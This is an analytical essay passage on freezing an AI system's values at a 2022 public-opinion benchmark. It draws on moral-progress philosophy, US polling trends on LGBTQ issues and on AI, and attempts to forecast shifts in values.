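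The arguments also do not show that later opinion will correct the errors. Williams wants society to make large sacrifices to speed up moral and scientific learning, which would be unnecessary if errors corrected themselves. And later opinion cannot reveal an error that both publics share. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year, which Williams thinks is a catastrophe if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. If the publics of two dates both accept the practice, the item score will be close to 1, which is evidence that opinion was stable but not that it was right.

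Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, conclude from humanity's moral record that an AI system built to follow human preferences might be as likely to cause a disaster as to avert one. This goes further than the inductive argument, since knowing that public opinion is probably wrong about something does not tell us how often following it leads to disaster. It also counts as much against a benchmark updated every year as against a frozen one.

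### Grounds other than a later majority

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer ways to assess a moral change without counting its supporters. They argue that people judge such changes more reliably when they have good factual information and hear from those whom earlier debates excluded. They also treat greater consistency among moral judgements as one of ten types of moral progress.

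Smoking is the clearest case of a factual correction. Facts also played some part in the debate over interracial marriage. Opponents predicted that it would lead to social chaos or the degeneration of the "white race", which Buchanan and Powell count among the many dire predictions that failed. The failure of these predictions removes one argument against interracial marriage, though pollsters never recorded how many people relied on that argument. No comparable discovery explains the rise and fall in support for the death penalty.

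Testimony matters because people who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge its victims. Buchanan and Powell take this point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and illustrate it with a letter that Alexis de Tocqueville quoted. In it, a French aristocrat writes to her daughter as a caring grandmother, then approves of the torture and hanging of local people who had protested against taxes. Discrimination also produces what looks like evidence in its favor. If a society bars a group from education, people in that group have little chance to show their abilities, and others take this as proof that they have none.

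This ground strongly favours the later answer on interracial marriage, since most non-white adults already approved in 1968, when few white adults did. It gives less support to the later answer on smoking, because nonsmokers were already a majority in the 1960s and nobody had kept them out of the debate, though bar workers had less say than their customers. Today smokers are a small minority whose objections are easy to ignore. On the death penalty, both wrongly convicted prisoners and the families of murder victims may feel the public has not listened to them, and the two groups may want opposite things.

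As for consistency, most Americans in 1958 presumably thought that adults should choose their own spouses, so they needed a reason to make an exception for race. Such a reason became harder to find as the predictions of harm failed. Likewise, people who already objected to others filling the air with poisonous fumes had reason to object to second-hand smoke once they knew it was dangerous. Consistency does not settle the dispute over the death penalty. Opponents find it inconsistent to punish killing by killing, while supporters answer that a punishment should match the crime. People can also remove an inconsistency by giving up either of the conflicting beliefs, so this ground is not enough without the others.

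The same grounds can count against later opinion. Buchanan and Powell describe how eugenic propaganda persuaded many people in the United States and elsewhere that compulsory sterilisation, which they would otherwise have thought immoral, was a duty. Someone judging earlier opinion by current opinion at the height of that movement might have concluded that the earlier opposition was the mistake. Yet the new view depended on a false belief that "defective" people were endangering the human gene pool. It also made an exception to a generally accepted protection, at the expense of people with little power to object.

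A review in The New York Review of Books objects that theories of moral progress always defend the values of their own time and place, and that Buchanan and Powell's is no exception. Buchanan and Powell assume a broadly liberal point of view when they list interracial marriage and same-sex relations among the things people wrongly condemned. But some of their grounds do not depend on that list. A conservative can agree that false predictions are a poor basis for a moral rule. Buchanan and Powell present their account as provisional, which makes it easier to correct but does not free it from the bias of its time.

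How a new opinion spread also affects its value as evidence. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill produced this belief. The belief may still be true, but the person no longer has a reason to hold it. If Americans came to accept homosexuality mainly because politicians changed how they talked about it, the new view could be right, but its popularity would be weak evidence for it. Its popularity would count for more if people changed their minds after getting to know gay friends and relatives, because they would have learned something relevant.

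### The case that values are drifting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks recent changes in values may be doing serious harm. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, in which people copy each other's behaviour and groups with harmful habits die out. This process can keep up with changes in norms and surroundings only if cultures vary enough and face enough pressure. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease weeded out those with harmful norms. Today elites around the world share a single culture, hardly any cultures die, and people admire activists who push for large changes that no such pressure has tested. Norms can therefore drift in ways that harm the societies that hold them.

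Hanson's main example is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would become dominant within a few centuries.

This theory can also explain why so many American opinions became more liberal, without assuming that the change was progress. Hanson suggests that as wealth and peace relaxed the old pressures, people may have reverted to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, democracy and promiscuity and less religion and self-control. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values. If he is right, there may be good arguments for a new view even if they led few people to adopt it.

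The forecast of decline is the weakest part of the theory. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay based on an interview with Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but questions whether a smaller population must stop innovating. It cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading scholars of cultural evolution, who think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size.

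A norm can help a group survive and still be wrong. Buchanan and Powell mention the suggestion that bans on homosexuality spread because they raised birth rates in small, vulnerable societies. That might explain why the bans existed, but it would not justify them. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to survive. This is a good reason to care about survival, but it does not make the surviving values right.

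Buchanan and Powell also reject the idea that changing one norm is likely to unravel a whole society. They argue that a culture that fragile could never have adapted to anything, because adaptation requires that some parts can change while others stay the same. The failed predictions about interracial marriage support this argument, but they are weaker evidence against Hanson, because the harms he describes would take generations to appear. However, his examples of harmful drift do not include interracial marriage, so his theory gives no particular reason to prefer the 1958 answer.

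### What the past would miss in us

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues more narrowly that moral improvement and moral loss have happened side by side. The clearest improvements, such as the end of slavery in many places, benefited people who had been mistreated. Almost anyone in history who knew the facts would agree that those people are better off. There would be no such agreement about changes in other values. People from the past might be appalled that we rarely see our second cousins, or that we leave it to courts and officials to defend our honour. There is no obvious right balance between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact, and each culture strikes its own.

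Critics have replied that if these values change without any direction, moving away from ours makes them different but not worse. Others argue that the old and new values may serve the same purpose, for instance if courts now give people the protection that a fearsome reputation once did. Armstrong answers that people came to value honour for its own sake, so a substitute does not make up for the loss.

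Buchanan and Powell, by contrast, trace violent codes of honour to herding societies in lawless regions, where a man who let an insult pass might lose his livestock. Such codes lasted long after courts had made them unnecessary. Duelling continued even though most people, including most duellists, could see how destructive it was, because anyone who refused a challenge while others still accepted them faced disgrace. It is hard to call the end of such a practice a loss, but this explanation does not show that neglecting one's cousins is no loss either.

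The boundary in Armstrong's division is also hard to draw. Ending slavery took something from slaveholders, and some of them valued racial hierarchy in itself, not just the income. They could have agreed that freedom was better for the slaves and still opposed it. Even so, the division is useful for judging individual items. The old answer on interracial marriage denied identifiable people something they wanted, and they could say so. It is harder to say whom society wronged when views on extramarital sex became stricter.

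### What each view implies about a freeze

If the changes since 1960 were mostly progress, a freeze would have prolonged the harm that the old answers did to some people. It could also have prevented the public from learning that those answers were wrong. Buchanan and Powell recommend trying out moral changes in stages, for example by having a few jurisdictions legalise same-sex marriage first, so that people can observe the results and reverse the change if necessary. An AI system that discouraged every departure from the recorded answers would have made such trials rarer.

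But people who believe in progress need not expect it to be permanent. Buchanan and Powell argue that concern for outsiders can erode if harsh conditions return. A benchmark set before such a reversal could protect values worth keeping.

If values change at random, a freeze protects the values held on its date, which are no more correct than any others. Hanson's theory supports a freeze less than one might expect, because a benchmark set now would preserve the results of more than a century of drift, and using it everywhere would further reduce the variety he thinks cultures need. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself cause lock-in.

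People who do not know which view is right can compare the two possible mistakes. Let q be the chance that a coming change is an improvement, G the harm of missing an improvement, and B the harm of going through a bad change. A freeze does less expected harm if

q × G < (1 − q) × B

Suppose each mistake does one unit of harm a year for a century. G and B are then both 100, and a freeze is better only if q is below 50%. If people could recognise a bad change and reverse it after 20 years, B would fall to 20, and a permanent freeze would be better only if q were below 17%. Suppose instead that bad changes are permanent but the freeze lasts only 20 years, and that people learn during the freeze whether the change is good, perhaps from a country without one. G is then 20 and B is 100, and the freeze is better if q is below 83%. These figures are invented, but they show that whether people can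 undo a mistake may matter as much as whether they believe in progress.

Williams cites the Corwin Amendment as an attempt to make a mistake irreversible. The US Congress passed it in 1861, and it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked further amendments on the subject. Too few states ratified it for it to take effect. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have realised they might be wrong and should not have wanted to bind the country forever. Prohibition was easier to undo. A constitutional amendment banned alcohol outright instead of giving Congress the power to ban it, so repeal required another amendment, which Americans eventually passed.

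Williams recommends sunset clauses, which end a policy unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. A frozen benchmark could have one too, although the benchmark would still be influencing the public when they decided whether to renew it.

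## A benchmark set in 2022, judged from 2026

Freezing values at 2022 would probably take less retraining than freezing them at an earlier date, because some current language models already reproduce recent opinion better than older opinion. Liu and colleagues compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey on the 75 opinion questions shared by all three. GPT-5, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both came closest to the latest wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022.

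The researchers asked each model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer to a question. They then scored the estimates against the recorded shares, using the formula of Santurkar and colleagues. For each model, they kept only the countries where its score was within 0.02 of the score for a worldwide average. They suggest that the latest wave did best because the people who rate models' answers during training hold present-day views, and because the internet has made more recent text available.

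The design somewhat favours the latest wave, because the researchers used that wave to select the countries. If a model matched a country partly by luck in that wave, the luck would not carry over to earlier waves. The prompt also asked for the model's "understanding of how humans may respond", so the scores measure what a model knows about public opinion, not what it tells a user who wants advice. The comparison ends in 2022, so it cannot show whether the models are closer to the public of 2022 or of 2026.

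The result may not hold for every population. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with several years of a survey of computer security staff and found that no model meaningfully tracked how the staff's answers had changed.

Developers who wanted a model to give the public's 2022 answers would still have to train it to do so. GPT-5 matched the latest survey wave best, but its average score across 66 countries was only 0.86. On most of the questions below, the public's answers in 2022 and 2026 match more closely than that, although the scores cover different questions.

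The latest wave is also older than its end date suggests. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, date its American answers to 2017 and its Chinese answers to 2018. A benchmark built from it in 2022 would already have been five years out of date for the United States. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) still treats the wave as the ground truth for judging how well models represent Americans, Germans and other groups. Old answers can remain the standard without anyone deciding to freeze them, because large international surveys take years to repeat.

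### Acceptance since 2022

American opinion on homosexuality and gender has become less accepting since 2022. The table compares Gallup's results from May 2026 with earlier ones.

| Question | Earlier | May 2026 | Change | Margin of the change | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 71% (2022) | 65% | −6 | about 6 | 0.94 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 71% (2022) | 62% | −9 | 6 to 7 | 0.91 |
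| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 46% (2021) | 38% | −8 | 6 to 7 | 0.92 |

In 2026 the marriage question had a margin of error of 4 points. Only about 750 people answered each of the other two questions, so their margin was 5. If the earlier margin was also 4 points for marriage, and 4 or 5 for the others, the margin of error for the change is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, for marriage and between 6.4 and 7.1 for the others. The falls on gay relations and gender are larger than chance would usually produce, while the fall on marriage is at the limit of what chance would usually produce.

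Starting from a peak also exaggerates a fall, since the highest reading in a series is often high partly by chance. Pooling two years at each end reduces this problem. Support for same-sex marriage averaged 71% in 2022 and 2023 and 66.5% in 2025 and 2026, a fall of 4.5 points with a margin of error of about 4 points. Support also fell in each of the last three polls, from 71% to 69%, 68% and then 65%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

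A benchmark set in 2022 would so far have preserved more acceptance than the public now expresses, whereas one set in 1990 would have preserved disapproval near its peak. But the majority views have not changed since 2022. Most Americans still support same-sex marriage and accept gay relations, and more than half called changing one's gender morally wrong in both 2021 (51%) and 2026 (57%). A system using the 2022 benchmark would therefore behave differently from one using 2026 views only if it took account of the size of the majority.

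Gallup's table has no figure on gender for 2022. Designers would have had to use the 46% from 2021 or the 43% from 2023, the first reading after ChatGPT's release.

### Which groups changed

Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) attributes most of the recent change to Republicans. The first figure in each pair is from 2022 for the first two questions and 2021 for the third.

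| Question | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 55% → 37% | 73% → 67% | 87% → 87% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 56% → 35% | 72% → 64% | little change, now 81% |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 22% → 5% | 48% → 42% | 67% → 60% |

Gallup's party subgroups are small, so changes in their results are uncertain. If about 300 of the 1,001 respondents were Republicans, their margin of error on the marriage question was about 7 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls was about 10. The 18-point fall among Republicans is well beyond that margin, but the 6-point fall among independents could be due to chance.

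A benchmark that stored each party's answers separately would be most out of date for Republicans, with item scores of about 0.8 on all three questions. In 2026, a Republican consulting a system that used it would read that most Republicans support same-sex marriage, when almost two-thirds do not.

Two other surveys also show the national decline. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage was 69% in 2022, 67% in 2023 and 2024, and 65% in 2025. PRRI, a US research organisation that studies religion and public life, interviewed more than 22,000 adults in 2025. If its earlier samples were about as large, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. In the GSS, the share calling same-sex relations "not wrong at all" fell from 61% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. The GSS used a mix of interview methods in both years, so comparing them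 is safer than comparing either with years before the pandemic.

The surveys differ more on who changed. PRRI found that 49% of Republicans favoured same-sex marriage in 2025, up from 34% in 2015, while Gallup found 37% in 2026. Some of the gap may come from wording. PRRI asks about "allowing same-sex couples to marry legally", while Gallup asks whether the law should recognise their marriages with the same rights as traditional ones. In the GSS, acceptance of same-sex relations fell between 2021 and 2024 by seven points among Republicans and five among Democrats, whose views hardly changed in Gallup's polls.

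### Whether AI caused the fall

The case for freezing at 2022 depends on the possibility that AI influenced later answers. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and by the following May the share of Americans calling gay relations morally acceptable had fallen from 71% to 64%. It has fallen only two points since, though Pew Research Center (2026) reports that Americans now use chatbots more than ever. Support for same-sex marriage, by contrast, held at 71% until May 2023 and fell afterwards. The timing of this second decline is consistent with an AI influence, but most of the first decline came before chatbots were widely used.

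*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on testing models, reports that several studies found a left-libertarian leaning in major models. If people had moved towards the views that chatbots express, acceptance of gay relations should therefore have grown. This evidence is only suggestive, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models can shift the posts they edit in a different direction from their stated opinions. But the experiment by Velez and colleagues gives little reason to expect a large effect, since contested social issues such as abortion rarely came up in everyday conversations with a chatbot.

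The decline has plausible political causes. Gallup points out that it came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* that in the last five years most Republican-controlled states have passed laws restricting transgender minors' access to medical treatment, school bathrooms or sports, and that the Southern Baptist Convention called in 2025 for a ban on same-sex marriage. In Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*, the Gallup editor Jeffrey Jones suggests that the 2024 election campaign may have contributed. The campaign cannot have started the decline, because Republican support for same-sex marriage had already dropped below half in 2023, according to Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S*.

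These data cannot rule out an effect of AI, which might even have slowed the decline. Gallup interviews different people each year, and its published tables do not separate those who use chatbots from those who don't. Comparing the two groups would not settle the matter anyway, because they may differ in age, education and politics, and people who never use a chatbot still read posts that AI helped to write. A good study would have followed the same people from before they first used a chatbot, which is no longer possible for many adults.

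This makes the freeze hard to defend. If AI had no effect on the public's answers, the 2026 answers are as much the public's own as the 2022 answers, and the freeze merely keeps an older set. If AI did have an effect, nobody can measure it or subtract it from the 2026 answers.

### Changes on other subjects

Opinion on other subjects has moved in both political directions since 2022, though few of the changes are large. PRRI found that support for laws protecting gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations fell from 80% in 2022 to 72% in 2025, which gives an item score of 0.92. In the GSS, the share of respondents saying the country spends too little on racial issues fell from 56% in 2022 to 51% in 2024.

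Opinion on abortion moved the other way. The share of GSS respondents who would allow a legal abortion for any reason rose from 56% in 2021 to 59% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. A benchmark set in 2022 would have reflected most of that rise if it used the 2022 survey rather than the 2021 one.

Support for the death penalty has risen since 2021 in Pew's surveys, but in Gallup's telephone polls it has fallen below half for the first time since 1971. Supporters and opponents could each cite a reputable series of polls to argue that a 2022 benchmark is out of date because opinion has since moved their way.

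### Attitudes to AI

Opinion about AI has changed more than any of these. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table scores "equally" as the middle answer.

| Survey | More excited | Equally | More concerned | Item score against 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
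| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 0.88 |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 0.90 |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 0.99 |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 0.98 |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 0.98 |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | – |

The share who were more concerned rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has barely changed since. A freeze in August 2023 instead of December 2022 would have matched 2026 opinion on this question almost exactly. An early date is attractive for most subjects because chatbots had not yet influenced the public. On AI, it also means that most people had little experience of what they were judging, since ChatGPT had been available for only about two weeks when Pew asked in December 2022.

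People can become more concerned about AI without changing their values. They may have wanted the same things in both years, such as secure jobs and trustworthy information, but come to see AI as a threat to those things. Expectations have continued to change. TechSpot (2026) reports that 71% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A benchmark should not store that answer as a value, because it is a forecast that events will prove right or wrong.

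Pew's question on excitement and concern also leaves most practical questions unanswered. Someone who is more concerned than excited may want developers to slow down, or may be content with the pace but want stricter rules for schools. They may fear fraud, unemployment or people losing control of AI systems. None of the question's three answer options shows whether a respondent thinks an AI system could have feelings or deserve protection from cruelty.

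A system frozen at 2022 would have to fill these gaps by inference, as one frozen in 1985 would have had to for same-sex marriage. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) explored a way to do this by training language models on the GSS answers of 68,846 Americans between 1972 and 2021 to predict opinions the survey had not recorded, including answers to questions it had not asked. Views on the moral status of AI would be hard to predict this way, because people could reason from how they think of animals, tools or other people and reach opposite conclusions.

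Filling the gaps would also create a conflict of interest. Most of the organisations able to build such a system are AI companies, and they would be deciding what the public of 2022 would have wanted about how fast to develop AI, how strictly to regulate it and what people owe to AI systems. An AI company would have had no comparable stake in questions about interracial marriage or smoking.

Even a 2022 survey that had asked directly about the moral status of AI would be hard to apply in 2026, because respondents would have been thinking of the systems they knew. If someone denied that "today's AI systems" could suffer, that answer would apply to later systems only if they were similar in the relevant ways, which the survey could not establish.

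### The earlier cases as a checklist

The benchmarks of 1960, 1990 and 2005 went wrong in six main ways, which designers could use to examine one from 2022.

| What to check | Earlier case | Possible case in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A consensus that later reverses | Interracial marriage | Hard to identify in advance |
| A mistaken belief about facts | Smoking and lung cancer | What AI systems can do |
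| A temporary peak | Disapproval of homosexuality around 1990 | Acceptance of gay relations |
| Dependence on wording | Same-sex marriage in 2005 | Rights of transgender people |
| Questions nobody had asked | Same-sex marriage before 1988 | Many questions about AI |
| Parties left out | Black Americans in 1958, animals | People under 18, animals, possibly AI systems |

The size of a majority does not help with the first check, because the majority against interracial marriage in 1958 was as large as the majority for it in 2021. Differences between age groups are a better clue. In 2026, 57% of Americans aged 18 to 34 called changing one's gender morally acceptable, compared with 40% of those aged 35 to 54 and 24% of those aged 55 and over. If younger people keep their views and later generations share them, the present majority against it will eventually become a minority. But acceptance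 has fallen since 2021, so extending the recent trend would suggest that the majority will grow.

Acceptance of gay relations seems to have peaked in 2022, at least for now. Gallup's readings were between 63% and 67% from 2017 to 2020, rose to 69% in 2021 and 71% in 2022, and have been between 62% and 64% since. Measured against 2026, the 2019 answer scores 0.99 and the 2022 answer 0.91. Averaging the five years to 2022 would give 67%, which scores 0.95. PRRI found a similar pattern in support for anti-discrimination laws, which rose from 71% in 2015 to 80% in 2022 and then fell to 72%.

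Nobody can yet tell whether the peak is a turning point or whether acceptance will grow again, as it did after the slowdown that began in the 1990s. Someone who replaced the 2022 answer with the 2026 one might be correcting an error, or might be recording a temporary dip, as designers in 2005 would have done.

Poll results on transgender people depend heavily on wording. In a 2025 PRRI survey, 71% of Americans agreed that transgender people "deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans", while 56% favoured laws requiring them to use the bathroom of their sex at birth. Among those who agreed with equal rights, 49% also favoured the bathroom laws, so about 35% of all adults held both views. A benchmark containing only the equal-rights question would make the public look strongly supportive, while one containing only Gallup's moral question would make it look disapproving. A system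 that had learned general principles from the equal-rights question would probably guess wrong about support for the bathroom laws.

A 2022 benchmark could include minorities better than the earlier ones did. In PRRI's 2025 survey, one in ten adults, or roughly 2,200 people, identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender or something similar. That is enough to report their views separately and, if designers wished, to give them more weight. Gallup's 1958 data would not have allowed either for black Americans. Subgroups such as transgender people would still be small in most national polls, and no adult survey from 2022 includes the Americans who have turned 18 since.

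### Forecasting the next changes

If forecasters could predict which answers would change, designers might correct a benchmark in advance or at least mark its doubtful items. The most careful attempt, *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022), proposes that an opinion spreads when people can defend it with arguments that both liberals and conservatives accept, such as appeals to harm, fairness and liberty. Arguments from authority or purity matter less in the theory because they mostly persuade conservatives.

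To measure this, the researchers asked people which arguments applied to each side of a question. A side's "argument advantage" is the average difference between the share who chose each widely accepted argument for that side and the share who chose it for the other, so it lies between −1 and 1. The forecast is

logit(share after t years) = logit(share now) + (α + β × argument advantage) × t

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. Past GSS trends gave a value of about 0 for α and 0.24 for β. An opinion held by half the public, with an advantage of 0.2, would therefore reach about 59% after eight years.

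The method worked well on past data. Starting from 2010, it predicted the 2018 answers to 63 moral questions with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. The researchers then published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next GSS results came out. For the 60 that appeared in the 2021 survey, the method got the direction of change right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for past trends. Its typical error was 5.4 points, only slightly better than the 5.7 from assuming no change.

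The method did worst on questions affected by events. Strimling and colleagues found the largest errors on free speech for people who advocate military rule, after the attack on the US Capitol, and other large errors on racism and the police, after the murder of George Floyd. When they excluded the 14 questions connected to such events, the method got the direction right on 76% of the rest. But they chose to exclude those questions after seeing the results, and designers in 2022 could not have known which ones to exclude.

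Language models have had mixed results at forecasting changes in values. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, gave them past GSS figures and asked for later ones. In one test, GPT-3.5 predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions from a 2010 starting point. Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 answers. The test was easier than a real 14-year forecast because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and may have included reports of surveys taken after 2010.

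A stricter test used GPT-4o, whose training ended before the 2024 survey began. The model received six earlier survey results for the share of people who said same-sex relations were not wrong, from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. It predicted 69% for 2024, but the actual figure was 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure would have cut the error from 14 points to 7. The model's 90% range, from 66% to 72%, was also too narrow. Its forecast of support for legal marijuana was closer, at 73% compared with an actual figure of about 68%.

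Pi and colleagues trained models on how groups' answers had changed between two waves of the World Values Survey, gave them news events that might affect each subject, and had them predict the next wave. For American groups, the best small model scored 80 out of 100 on questions it had trained on, compared with 54 for the same model when it knew only the group's age, sex, education and income. The researchers did not compare these forecasts with simply repeating each group's last answer. They also recorded only the most common answer in each group, so a majority that shrank from 70% to 55% would count as no change. The predicted wave took place in 2017 and 2018, before any of the models existed.

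Forecasts based on generational differences depend on which survey is used. Gallup wrote in 2024 that support for same-sex marriage should resume its growth in the coming decades if younger people remain more supportive. In its 2026 poll, adults under 35 were 26 points more supportive than those aged 55 and over. In PRRI's 2025 survey, adults under 30 were only six points more supportive than those aged 65 and over. That gap had narrowed since 2015 because support fell from 71% to 67% in the younger group and rose from 41% to 61% in the older one. If PRRI is right, the replacement of older generations by younger ones will add very little support. In the GSS, the share of people under 30 who see nothing wrong with same-sex relations also fell by ten points between 2021 and 2024.

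A designer in 2022 could therefore have identified some answers that were likely to change, but not reliably the ones that later generations would regard as mistakes. Argument advantage comes closest to identifying those mistakes, because it measures the reasons people can offer as well as the number who agree. But it counts only some kinds of reasons, and a conservative who values authority or purity need not accept that an opinion is better because it spreads without appeals to either. The method also gives each opinion a constant direction of change, so it could not have predicted both the rise in acceptance of gay relations before 2022 and the fall afterwards. Strimling and colleagues expect it to do better over longer periods, as the effects of single events fade, and their published forecasts run to 2030.
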